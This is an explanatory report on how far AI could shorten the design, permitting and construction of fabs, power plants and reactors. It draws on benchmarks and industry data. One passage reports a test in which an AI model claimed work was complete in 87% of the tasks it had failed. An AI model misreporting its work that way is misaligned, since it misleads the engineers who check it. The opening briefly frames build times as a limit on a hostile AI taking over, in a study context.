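# How far AI could shorten the design, construction and commissioning of industrial projects

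## The phases of an industrial project and how long each takes

An industrial project covers the work from the decision to build a plant until the plant runs at its planned output. This usually takes three to five years for a chip factory (a "fab") and one to three for a battery installation, and often more than ten for a large nuclear power station. Some people expect advanced AI to build new industrial plants in months. Others think projects will still take years because of concrete, machines and chip yields (the share of manufactured chips that work), however good the planning is.

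The dispute matters for AI risk because an AI system that turned against people might need factories that don't exist yet. Building them would take time, during which people could notice the system and stop it.

Lead time is the usual term for the time from the decision to build a plant, or the order for a machine, until it is in use.

### From decision to full output

A project starts with an investment decision. Managers present a demand forecast, a rough design, a site and a cost estimate to a board and its lenders, who decide whether to fund it. In the design phase that follows, engineers develop the rough design into one a contractor can price and build. Detailed engineering, a stage of this phase, produces the drawings, calculations and specifications that buyers and builders use.

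Permitting uses those plans, along with studies of matters such as water use and emissions, to obtain legal permission to build and operate. The applicant's lawyers and consultants write the application, and public officials decide whether to approve it. Procurement means choosing, ordering and receiving equipment and materials based on the specifications. The owner's buyers choose what to order, but most of the waiting is for manufacturers to start on the order (queue time) and then make the item (fabrication time).

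Construction crews use the drawings and delivered materials to put up the building on the site and install its equipment. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, said in a talk reported by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest that building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million working hours. The cleanroom of such a plant holds about 2,000 machines, with an average of 50 pipe, cable and duct connections each.

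During commissioning, engineers from the owner, the contractor and the machine makers test, tune and start up the installed equipment until the plant works. The order is somewhat different in semiconductor fabs. Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real* describes a sequence in which engineers test the building's own systems under load before connecting the production machines. Ramp-up is the last phase, in which the plant's operators and process engineers raise output from its initial level to the planned level at acceptable quality.

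Real projects don't keep to this order. In the American power industry, owners now pay deposits on turbines and other equipment with long delivery times "often before permits are secured", an executive of the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell told the trade magazine POWER in *Ready, Go, Set*. Fab builders often design around production machines whose makers are still changing them. Because the phases overlap, adding up their lengths overstates the total. The overlap also makes a project's starting point somewhat unclear, since a company that has paid a deposit on a turbine has in some sense decided to build, even if its board hasn't yet given final approval.

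### Chip factories

The broadest set of measurements comes from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. It uses an industry database to count the days from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, a little under two years. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and Southeast Asia (781).

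Build times differ less between regions than the reputation of East Asian builders might suggest, with Japan and the Americas five months apart. Fabs in the United States took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Plant size does not seem to explain the long build times. The largest plants in the sample, those able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took between 655 and 731 days depending on the region.

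VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permitting rules. His figures capture little of that effect, because they measure time from the start of construction and most of the wait for permits comes earlier. They also exclude expansions of existing sites, which leading firms often prefer, and they stop at first production, when a fab may still be far from its planned output.

Exyte's figures fill in the months before construction. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* sets them out by region:

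| Region | Permits and design (months) | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 13 | 19 |

The totals use the low end of the range for permits and design. With the high end, and no overlap between design and construction, an American fab would take 44 months and a Taiwanese one 26. Tom's Hardware attributes Taiwan's lead to quicker permits and construction crews that work around the clock. Blaschitz also credits experience, saying that Taiwanese builders need far less detail in their drawings because they do the same job every day. Exyte sells a digital simulation service meant to speed up Western projects, so it has a reason to stress how slow those projects are. But its ranking of Taiwan ahead of Europe and the United States agrees with VerWey's.

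Exyte's figures for Taiwan and the United States have different end points. In Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, Taiwan's 19 months run from permitting and design to handover, when the builder gives the facility to its owner. In Semiconductor Digest's report of Blaschitz's talk, the American 38 months run until wafer production can start, which can be long after handover. VerWey's Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s took 642 days, or 21 months, from the start of construction to production, while Exyte gives 13 months for construction. Eight months of installing and testing machines after handover would explain the difference, though the two samples may simply contain different plants.

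After construction, a plant needs more time to ramp up production. C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors on an April call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and "another one to two years to ramp it up" (TSMC, 2026). He said on the same call that construction of the company's second Arizona fab was complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027, at least fourteen months later. In July, Wei put the lead time at five to seven years, which included developing a new generation of chip technology as well as building and ramping up the capacity (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

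Accurate answers to how long a fab takes can therefore range from 13 months to seven years. Elon Musk, who wants new fabs in one or two years, says chipmakers quoted him five years "to get to production", Tom's Hardware reported. That is two and a half times VerWey's average, but both figures may well be right, because VerWey's count leaves out everything before the first day of construction. Wei's numbers also call for some caution. When he gave them in April, he was explaining why customers would have to wait and why newcomers could not easily catch up, so he had no reason to give short estimates.

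### Power plants

Published figures for power plants disagree even more. *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration, lists lead times that are inputs to a forecasting model, not measurements. *Speed to Deploy*, from the Solar Energy Industries Association, the trade body of American solar companies, gives US averages without a method or the start and end points of the count. Gorgian's *Delivering the Energy Transition* summarises estimates that EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, drew from the literature and expert judgment. *Energy development times*, a data file from the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, counts from when a project is first considered until the plant reaches its full rated capacity.

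| Years, by type of plant | EIA | SEIA | Gorgian | Thunder Said Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 1 | 1.7 | 2–3 | – |
| Solar | 2 | 1.4 | 3–6 | 4 |
| Wind (on land for EIA and SEIA) | 3 | 1.8 | – | 6 |
| Gas, combustion turbine only | 2 | 2.6 | – | – |
| Gas, combined cycle (adds a steam turbine) | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Nuclear, large reactor | 6 | 15.3 | over 10 | 13 |

Solar shows most clearly how the choice of starting point changes the estimate. Gorgian divides a solar project into two to four years of development, which includes permits and the grid connection, and one to two years of construction and commissioning. SEIA's 1.4 years would fit within construction and commissioning alone, although SEIA calls its figures a "development timeline". As a solar lobby, SEIA has an interest in reporting short times for solar and long ones for nuclear, and its solar figure is below EIA's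 while its nuclear figure is far above. But its nuclear figure isn't very far from Thunder Said Energy's 13 years. If anything, the outlier is EIA's figure of six years, for which EIA assumes that American builders will be about as fast as the faster builders abroad.

Reactor construction times vary widely. *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, gives times for the three reactors that joined the grid in 2025, ranging from 62 months for a Chinese unit to 163 months for an Indian one. The anti-nuclear group WISE International (2025) reports an average of 9.6 years from the start of construction to grid connection for the seven reactors that started up in 2024. So few reactors finish in any year that a single late one moves the average a lot, and supporters and critics of nuclear power can each choose a year that suits their case.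 The historical record is more favourable to the industry, with Sustainability by Numbers' *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?* finding that 83% of reactors took less than a decade. The fastest was a small American reactor of the 1950s, which took 21 months, and the slowest was the second unit at Watts Bar in Tennessee, which took 43 years because its owner stopped work on it midway.

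Plans are a poor guide to how long projects take. Boston University's *Investment Risk for Energy Infrastructure Construction Is Highest for Nuclear Power Plants* found that the average energy project takes almost two years longer to build than its planners expected. AI could save time partly by preventing such overruns, so the size of the saving depends on the baseline. If AI only made projects finish on schedule, the saving would be large compared with past projects' actual durations, but zero compared with the plan.

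### The critical path

Making one task faster does not always finish a project sooner. POWER cites an estimate by the engineering firm Black & Veatch that a data centre takes 18 months from final investment decision to operation, while the grid and power infrastructure to serve it can take three to six years. With a power delay that long, finishing the building in nine months would only leave it idle for longer.

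Planners handle this with the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project, which fixes its earliest finish date. Take an invented factory with five tasks:

| Task | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design the plant | 6 | – |
| Order and receive the main machine | 18 | design |
| Get the permits | 8 | design |
| Put up the building | 8 | permits |
| Install the machine, commission and ramp up | 8 | machine and building |

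This project has two chains of dependent steps. Design, machine delivery and start-up take 6 + 18 + 8 = 32 months. Design, permits, building and start-up take 6 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 30. The chain through the machine is critical because it is longer, so the factory takes 32 months. If robots put up the building in four months instead of eight, the factory still takes 32, because the hall is finished before the machine arrives. If the manufacturer halves its delivery time to nine months, the chain through the machine shrinks to 23 months, but the project only drops to 30, because permits and building now take longer than the machine. Halving the design time saves the full three months, because both chains include design.

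There is a simple rule for how much a speed-up can achieve. Call the length of the critical path 1, and suppose AI does a share *p* of it *s* times as fast. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p* and the accelerated part takes *p*/*s*, so the total falls to

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

of what it was. Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which they use for programs that can only partly run in parallel. With *p* = 0.25, a tenfold speed-up brings the total to 0.775, and an infinite one to 0.75. Even work done in no time at all saves only a quarter.

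A quarter is roughly the share of an American fab's schedule that permits and design take up. Exyte's figures show them taking 14 of 38 months, and adding Wei's one to two years of ramp-up would extend the total to between 50 and 62 months, making their share 23 to 28%. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' numbers, but it suggests that even with instant design and permits, an American fab would still need three to four years to reach full output.

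The rule also gives the minimum share of a project that AI must speed up to meet a given deadline. For a five-year project to finish in six months, everything that AI leaves untouched must take less than six months, or 10% of the original path, because the accelerated part also takes some time. People who expect new industry in months are therefore assuming that *p* is above 90%, and even a very high *s* can't make up for a lower *p*.

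The formula assumes that the same chain of tasks stays critical, which is often false. In the example, the machine arrived early and a different chain became critical, so the formula would have given 23 months when the project took 30. The formula also assumes that the order of tasks is fixed. A good planner can start some tasks before their predecessors finish, as the power companies do with their turbine deposits, and this can shorten a project without making any single task faster. An AI might be better at that kind of rearrangement than at anything else on the list, and the formula would leave out the time it saved.

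### Cognitive and full automation

How large *p* can get depends above all on whether robots do the manual work. Under cognitive automation, AI does the office, engineering and management work while people do the manual work. Under full automation, AI still does the cognitive work, but robots do the manual work. Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often just assume different kinds of automation.

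Cognitive automation applies to nearly all of design, the applicant's side of permitting, and the choosing and ordering in procurement. In construction and commissioning it can plan, schedule, inspect and diagnose, but it cannot do physical work such as pouring concrete or bolting down a pump. Blaschitz gives a figure of 30 to 40 million working hours for a large fab, equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 people working full time for a year. Better management would waste fewer of those hours, but people would still have to work the rest.

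In theory, full automation removes that limit. Robots could work every night, as crews in Taiwan already do, and an owner with enough of them would not have to compete for scarce electricians. Projects would still be subject to the physical minimum time, which is the shortest time a process can take with known methods, however well anyone plans it. Concrete, for example, takes days to harden whether people or robots pour it. Officials may also still take as long as they like to approve a plant, unless governments hand that work to AI too. Until there are enough robots, people will have to build the robot factories at today's human pace.

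## Design and engineering

Engineers do nearly all of a plant's design on computers, so cognitive automation should shorten this phase more than most. According to Exyte, design and permits together take 14 to 20 months for an American fab. Some of that time is labour, which AI can speed up, but the rest is spent waiting for information, decisions and test results, which AI can shorten much less.

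### From feasibility study to construction drawings

The first step is a feasibility study, which compares possible sites, sizes and technologies and puts a rough cost on each. Engineers spend much of it looking things up in old project files, standards and supplier catalogues, and AI already does some of the searching. The American reactor developer NuScale uses a tool called AtomAssist that answers engineers' questions and links each answer to its source document (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). General-purpose models can also produce a first concept. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 written descriptions of mechanical parts and devices to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its 3D models met all the listed requirements in every case.

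Front-end engineering then settles the main equipment, the layout and the flow of materials in enough detail for a firm cost estimate. For a chemical plant, and for the gas and chemical systems of a fab, the central documents are piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which show how the pipes, valves and sensors connect. Researchers have built AI tools for much of the work around these diagrams. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), a paper on an open platform for AI agents in chemical engineering, cites an agent that creates P&IDs from a written description. *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) describes agents that turn a process diagram into a simulation.

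Simulation tools work best when the process is in machine-readable form, but many diagrams are just pictures. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) describes engineers tracing lines by hand through PDF files, which is slow and error-prone. AI can convert the pictures, and in the two case studies in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026), it did so more accurately when it listed the equipment before working out the connections.

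Detailed engineering takes up most of the design hours, because someone has to specify every beam, cable and reinforcing bar. Many teams work in a building information model (BIM), a 3D model whose objects carry data such as their material and storey. AI models can edit a BIM by writing code. A typical request in the benchmark *BIBIMBAP* (2026) is to delete all doors on the first floor. Other AI tools check designs against building regulations. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) describes a tool that reads regulations written in plain language and writes scripts to look for violations.

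Clash checking compares the work of different disciplines to find places where, say, an air duct runs through a beam. Ordinary software has long been able to find such collisions in a 3D model. AI can also check for problems that geometry alone doesn't reveal, such as a drawing that contradicts the written specification. After the corrections, AI can assemble the drawing package and look for gaps, but a responsible engineer still approves and signs the drawings and releases them for construction.

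### What independent tests found

*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the construction drawings of real bridges and tunnels. The models answered questions about printed sheets, redrew prints as editable files, and designed new sheets by adapting old ones. In a design task, a model might have to widen a slab from 325 to 350 cm, which changes the number of reinforcing bars, their lengths and every total that depends on them. A program then compared the model's file with the original designers' file.

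The results for an older and a newer OpenAI model, as scores out of 100, show where the progress has been:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about one sheet | 72.2 | 93.3 |
| Redraw one page | 59.8 | 91.2 |
| Redraw a whole set of pages | 36.6 | 87.8 |
| Put each line on the right layer | 40.8 | 59.9 |
| Get the changed values right in a new design | 40.3 | 47.9 |

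(A layer groups lines of one kind, such as reinforcement, so that engineers can edit them together. Prints don't show it.)

Reading and redrawing scores improved by 21 to 51 points, and design scores by less than eight. GPT-6 Astra usually noticed which values had to change, removing 82% of the old ones, but it got fewer than half of the new ones right. In one task it calculated 7,902 mm for a reinforcing bar that should have been 8,712 mm and left another bar unchanged, which made every total wrong. Submitting the old page unchanged would have given a page score six points higher. There were only 19 design tasks, and the scoring did not cover whether the structure would stand up or comply with regulations, so the 48% is a rough measure of one skill.

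Zou and colleagues found the same weakness in mechanical design. They had GPT-6 Astra rebuild 11 existing models as editable ones, and only four were valid and survived all ten changes the researchers then made to their dimensions. In one failure, making a housing deeper closed up its holes. GPT-6 Astra also modelled three sets of parts from drawings, but only one set fitted together. The researchers also criticize its slowness, as the longest run took 3 hours and 41 minutes. That is a drawback for a single designer who wants quick feedback, but it matters far less than the errors in a phase that lasts many months, especially as many copies of GPT-6 Astra can work at once.

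Moving work between programs is another weak point. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that required passing a design through several programs, 6 of 168 runs succeeded. In one failed run, the agent lost the drawing's scale when importing the file into the next program. *EngiWorld* did not test GPT-6 Astra, whose jump on bridge drawings suggests that these scores are already somewhat out of date. The same goes for *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), where the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly answered 53% of questions about large engineering drawings.

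*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the checks that come before release by planting errors, such as broken references, in real drawing sets and asking the agents to find them. The agents often failed because they never found the right sheet. Software that prepared the documents for them raised the average score for finding conflicts between drawings and specifications by about 21 points, but slightly lowered scores on some visual tasks. Three of the four authors work for Nomic, which makes that software, and each task ran only once.

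Models do reasonably well on building rules when they can choose from a list of answers. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code, and the best got 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. On open questions, architects and fire engineers rated the accuracy of five systems at only 57 to 65%. These were older models, and newer ones would probably do better. Disagreement among the experts is a more lasting problem. They disagreed so much about the answers to 32 of the 100 open questions that the researchers left those questions out. Where experienced professionals can't agree on a rule, a designer has to ask the authority, however good the AI is.

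These scores all measure single tasks. They cannot be used to estimate how much AI would shorten the design phase, let alone how much earlier a project would finish, because the phase also includes finding and fixing mistakes. A model that gets half the changed values right may save no time if an engineer has to recalculate every value to find the errors.

### What companies report

NuScale Power reports that its AI tools reduced "the time required to find relevant information" by as much as 80% in an initial proof of concept. The saving in total design time would be smaller, because searching is only part of an engineer's work. If a team's engineers spent a quarter of their hours searching, a hypothetical but not unreasonable share, the best-case 80% cut would reduce their total hours by 20% (0.25 × 0.80). The saving in calendar time would be smaller still if the team also had to wait for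 others.

Aalo Atomics, an American start-up that wants to make small sodium-cooled reactors in a factory, also promotes its use of AI. Its work with Microsoft mainly concerns licence applications rather than reactor design. In a slide deck, Kessler (2026) lists engineering and simulation among the uses of the firm's "digital twins", computer models that mirror real equipment, and puts the savings from the firm's own software at $6.3 million a year. These savings come from cancelled software subscriptions, so they don't indicate how long the design took.

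Aalo Atomics's schedule is a better test, and it doesn't show an obvious acceleration. In November 2025 the company was still aiming to start a chain reaction in its pilot plant, Aalo-X, in July 2026. By the following spring, its slides listed the first quarter of 2027 for the pilot. The date for the first commercial unit also slipped, within about two months, from the third quarter of 2028 to 2029. Nuclear start-ups miss dates for many reasons, and outsiders can't tell from these figures whether Aalo moved faster than it would have without AI.

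Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA have a more ambitious aim. They want to halve reactor development times with a project called Prometheus, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026). That target covers much more than design. Argonne National Laboratory's explanation for the delays is plausible. It says teams work in separate systems and keep what they know in disconnected files, so they start each new reactor design almost from scratch. The planned AI agents would pass design changes from one discipline to the next.

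### What slows design besides labour

Even an AI that made no mistakes would have to wait for data. The foundation under a large pump depends on the pump's weight and the position of its bolts, which the manufacturer often confirms only after the order. Data on soil strength comes from drilling at the site. Designers often work with assumptions and correct them later, but each wrong assumption leads to more design changes. The problem is worse in chip fabs, where the production machines are still changing.

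Clients also change their minds about the plant's capacity, its product or how much they are willing to spend. AI should make such changes cheaper. I would guess that clients of human design offices ask for more changes when changes are cheaper, and I see no reason for clients of automated offices to behave differently.

In many countries a licensed engineer has to approve structural drawings and is legally responsible for them. If AI produces ten times as many drawings a week, that engineer's checking becomes the bottleneck, and the engineer can't rely on the AI's own reports to speed it up. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had reported the work complete in 87% of the tasks it failed. In one of these runs, it gave a mounting hole the wrong role and stated in its final report that all requirements were met. Zou and colleagues also conclude that professionals still have to verify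 what GPT-6 Astra produces. A second AI could do much of the checking, but it might miss the same errors as the first, and a licensed engineer would still have to approve the drawings where the law requires it.

New designs also need physical tests. Before its first commercial unit, Aalo plans a sodium test loop, a small chain-reaction test, a full-scale prototype without nuclear fuel, and the pilot plant. On its latest schedule, these steps run from early 2026 to early 2027, and the commercial unit follows in 2029. Better simulations could cut the number of tests, and under full automation robots could build the rigs faster. But tests have a physical minimum time, such as the six weeks needed to run a pump for a thousand hours.

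### First plants and repeated designs

Most of this effort goes into the first plant of its kind. In an invented example, a first plant takes 60 months, including 18 for design, and a copy takes 46 months, including 4 for design. An AI that makes design five times as fast would cut 14.4 months (24%) from the first project and 3.2 months (7%) from the copy. An economy that builds the same robot factory a hundred times would therefore gain little from faster design after the first few.

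Standard designs save that time with or without AI. The engineering company Bechtel (2025) plans to turn NVIDIA's blueprint for very large AI data centres into repeatable modules, and "aims to cut data center build times". This aim concerns the finish date, which matters most, but Bechtel gives no measured saving. If the modules work as planned, much of the gain will come from reusing the design and making parts off site.

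However, a reactor design can still need a lot of detailed engineering after regulators approve it, because the approval covers its safety case. NuScale's reactor was the first small modular design to win approval from the US nuclear regulator. Yet in June 2026 the supplier Paragon won a contract to complete final design work supporting the reactor, according to a list of announcements by NuScale Power. A design that is complete for one country may also need changes for another.

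### Changes, rework and two nuclear projects

Correcting a wrong dimension takes minutes on a screen but can take weeks once the concrete has hardened. AI that finds errors before designers issue the drawings could therefore save more time on site than in the design office. Nuclear plants are the usual examples because they are complex and any change may require new safety analysis.

The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected two new Westinghouse AP1000 reactors to cost about $14 billion and start up in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost more than $30 billion and entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when work on site began, so crews sometimes waited for drawings or redid work after the drawings changed. The project also suffered from badly made prefabricated modules, an inexperienced workforce and Westinghouse's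 bankruptcy in 2017. Design problems contributed to the seven-year delay, but it is unclear whether they account for one year of it or four.

The French company EDF is building two EPR reactors at Hinkley Point C in south-west England. The project's managing director, Stuart Crooks, said in January 2024 that the builders had to change the design to meet British regulation. ENR's *UK Hinkley Point Nuclear Megaproject Faces New Delay, Cost Hike* reported that about 7,000 changes had led to 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

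Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) reviewed the claim of 7,000 changes but could not identify what they were. It believes that about 5,000 date from the basic design stage between 2014 and 2018, and about 2,000 from the detailed design stage in 2019. Crews poured the first concrete for the first reactor in December 2018, so most of the changes probably altered drawings rather than finished structures. EDF put only 7% of the detailed-stage changes, or roughly 140, in its "significant impact" category. The extra steel and concrete added work on site, but that does not show that crews had to redo work they had already finished.

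EDF and the regulator, ONR, also disagree about the cause. ONR attributes many changes to lessons from other EPR projects and to site conditions. Neither is neutral, because ONR was judging its own influence and EDF had an overrun to explain. One of the best-documented changes was to the control systems, which originally relied on two software-based technologies developed by the same company, so a single bug might have disabled both. Regulators in several other countries also objected to this.

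EDF and its partner AREVA had proposed or discussed nearly all the major changes at Hinkley by 2012, six years before the first concrete. ONR accepts that carrying them out took more effort than the companies had estimated. So the difficulty was more in working each change through thousands of drawings, calculations and supplier documents than in spotting it. An AI that did this reliably would have been very valuable at Hinkley, but this was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill on bridge drawings.

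Even then, construction would not have kept pace with design. World Nuclear News' *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost* reported that in January 2024 EDF gave 2029, 2030 and 2031 as possible dates for the first unit, and that the earliest depended on hitting a productivity target for installing pipes, cables and equipment. Crooks also blamed slow civil construction and shortages of labour and materials. The average energy project in Boston University's data runs almost two years over its planned construction time. Better drawings could save at most that much on such a project, and probably less, because design errors are only one cause of overruns.

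### Did earlier design software shorten projects?

Computer-aided design replaced most drawing boards in the 1980s and 1990s, and building information modelling spread in the 2000s and 2010s. Vendors promised faster drafting, fewer clashes and less rework, much as AI companies do now. If those promises had been widely fulfilled, construction times should have fallen.

In VerWey's data on chip factories, construction times fell in China and rose in the United States, though builders in both countries could buy much the same software. His data don't capture time saved during design, but a large reduction in design clashes and rework should have shortened the construction times he measured. The builders of the Vogtle and Hinkley Point C nuclear plants had 3D design tools that reactor builders in the 1970s lacked, but both projects still fell behind schedule.

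This is only weak evidence that AI won't shorten projects, because fabs became far more complex over those decades and might have taken even longer without the software. Still, the record is a reason to be cautious about assuming that time saved on design work will shorten the whole project. Engineers probably used some of the time they gained to draw in more detail and compare more options.

Old practices also continued after the new tools arrived. Zheng and colleagues note that most parties to a civil engineering project still hold prints rather than the designers' files, and Mankodiya and colleagues describe 2D drawing sets as the main means of coordination even where designers begin with 3D models. Whenever one firm passes a drawing to another as a print, the recipient doesn't get all the information, and someone has to restore what is missing.

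Optimists can reply that AI could take over coordination too, whereas earlier software only sped up drafting. One result from Gao and colleagues supports this view. On four engineering problems, all 28 runs failed when the agents had to pass files through a prescribed series of programs. When the agents could choose their own software and route to the same target, 13 of 28 succeeded. Four problems is a very small sample, but the result suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how people have divided up the work.

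A company might therefore save much more time than companies do with today's tools if it used AI to keep the whole design in one place and its contractors accepted files instead of prints. Designing a familiar type of plant on a well-studied site could then take only the few weeks or months needed for supplier data and approvals. For a new type of reactor, the tests alone would probably still take a year or more.

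## Permits, licences and grid connection

A company with finished drawings still needs permission to build, and often separate permission to run the plant. *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the official review alone could once take five years for a new American reactor. AI already helps to write and read permit documents, but this paperwork accounts for only part of the wait.

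| Part of permitting | What takes the time | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | Site surveys, safety analyses, writing | Most of the writing and some of the analysis, but not a season of wildlife counts |
| Official review | Reading, checking, questions to the applicant | Reading, comparing and drafting, but officials still decide |
| Hearings and legal deadlines | Notice periods, public comments, hearings | Sorting comments and preparing evidence, but not the minimum periods |
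| Lawsuits and local refusal | Courts, councils, voters | Legal research, but not the verdict or the vote |

Preparing and reviewing applications is mostly document work. Law or politics determines how long hearings, comment periods, lawsuits and votes take, and a better-written application helps only if it gives people less to object to.

AI can also help objectors, such as a residents' group that cannot afford an engineer, to look for errors in a long safety analysis and challenge each one. Companies may also file more applications once AI makes them easier to write, and waits could grow if officials still read them at human speed.

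### AI tools for nuclear licences

The US Department of Energy (2026) tested AI on the applicant's side of nuclear licensing. A tool from the start-up Everstar converted a safety analysis written for the department's own approval process into sections of a commercial licence application. Commercial licences come from a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The tool produced 208 pages in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks, and listed the information still missing.

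That is a large saving on one task, but the safety analysis already existed and described a generic gas-cooled reactor. A real applicant also has to do the analysis and study the site. The single day doesn't include the check by an expert, who judged the result to be good. The department still planned to add a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

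Estimated savings for the whole process are much larger. The Department of Energy cites a study that puts the possible saving at up to 50% in both writing and reviewing the documents. Dave (2026), in the slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, estimates that a redesigned, AI-assisted process would cut labour by up to 77% and review time by 65%, so an 18-month review would take a little over six months. Nobody has yet run a full review this way, and Dave notes that doing so would require "political will" from government and commitment from industry.

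The NRC's own tools are more modest. Its first use of generative AI was SimplifAI, a chatbot launched in August 2025 that runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions from the agency's documents, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents. To help review requests to raise the output of existing reactors, the agency has built versions of SimplifAI with selected documents and ready-made prompts. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes them as "supporting, not replacing, professional judgment".

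In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was shortening reviews. Graham (2026) reports a saving of months in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. That would be quick progress, since in March she had told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots.

How much weight the claim can bear depends on what the months are measured against. The NRC's published yardstick is its own planned schedule. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page last updated in December 2025, compares planned and actual times for safety reviews:

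| Safety review | Planned (months) | Actual (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1, test reactor | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos Hermes 2, demonstration plant | 14 | 10 |
| Abilene Christian University, research reactor | 22 | 21 |
| NuScale US460, standard design | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1, power reactor | 27 | 18 |

These figures cannot isolate the effect of AI, and most do not involve AI at all. The Kairos, Abilene Christian and NuScale reviews finished one to four months early, and all of them ended before SimplifAI existed. Staff saved time on Hermes 2 by reusing environmental information from Hermes 1. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that parallel reviews and better management had already cut permit schedules by up to eight months.

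NRC staff could have used SimplifAI during the last few months of TerraPower's review, which had the largest saving and ended in December 2025. But the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) reports that the NRC had already shortened the schedule in July, before the chatbot's launch. A fair test would compare similar applications reviewed with and without AI under the same rules. That would be hard to arrange because there are so few reactor applications and the rules change every few months.

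### Deadlines and new rules

The schedule changed in 2025 mainly because of Executive Order 14300, which Donald Trump signed on 23 May. The order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its decisions, depending on the type of application. The agency adopted new target schedules the same day the order was signed. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had already required it to become more efficient.

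American law requires a hearing for certain reactor licences even if nobody objects. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for these hearings from 15 May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) reports that a policy statement followed, which put more emphasis on early public participation. The NRC couldn't abolish the hearings because only Congress can change the law that requires them.

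The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), published in March, proposes separate reforms for contested hearings, in which opponents argue against a licence before a panel of judges. The reforms would start hearings sooner, reduce the exchange of evidence beforehand and speed up appeals. The NRC finalised time limits for these hearings in October.

In the same month, the NRC finalized a rule that lets a company support its licence application with results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has tested (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The company must still show where its own design, site or hazards differ. For a reactor whose prototype has already run, this could save more time than any chatbot, because the company would not have to produce the same evidence twice.

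*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal for further changes to reactor licensing. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the rewriting to continue well into 2027, according to *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). The government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, so the agency's staff are under strong political pressure to keep to the schedule, whether or not they use AI.

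### Four reactors for a chemical plant

The reactor developer X-energy and the chemical company Dow applied in March 2025 to build four small gas-cooled reactors at Dow's site in Seadrift, Texas. The NRC issued the construction permit on 9 November 2026. *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the review took less than 18 months, a record for a contested case. The official count starts when the agency accepts an application. Counted from the day the companies applied, the process took a little over 19 months.

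AI probably contributed little to this speed. The NRC published the 18-month schedule in June 2025, two months before SimplifAI's launch. It based the schedule on the quality of the application and the talks that preceded it, according to X-energy's *NRC Publishes 18-Month Review Schedule for Xe-100 Construction Permit Application* (2025). The staff then used nearly all of the 18 months, so AI didn't get the permit out months early, though it may have helped them meet a deadline they would otherwise have missed.

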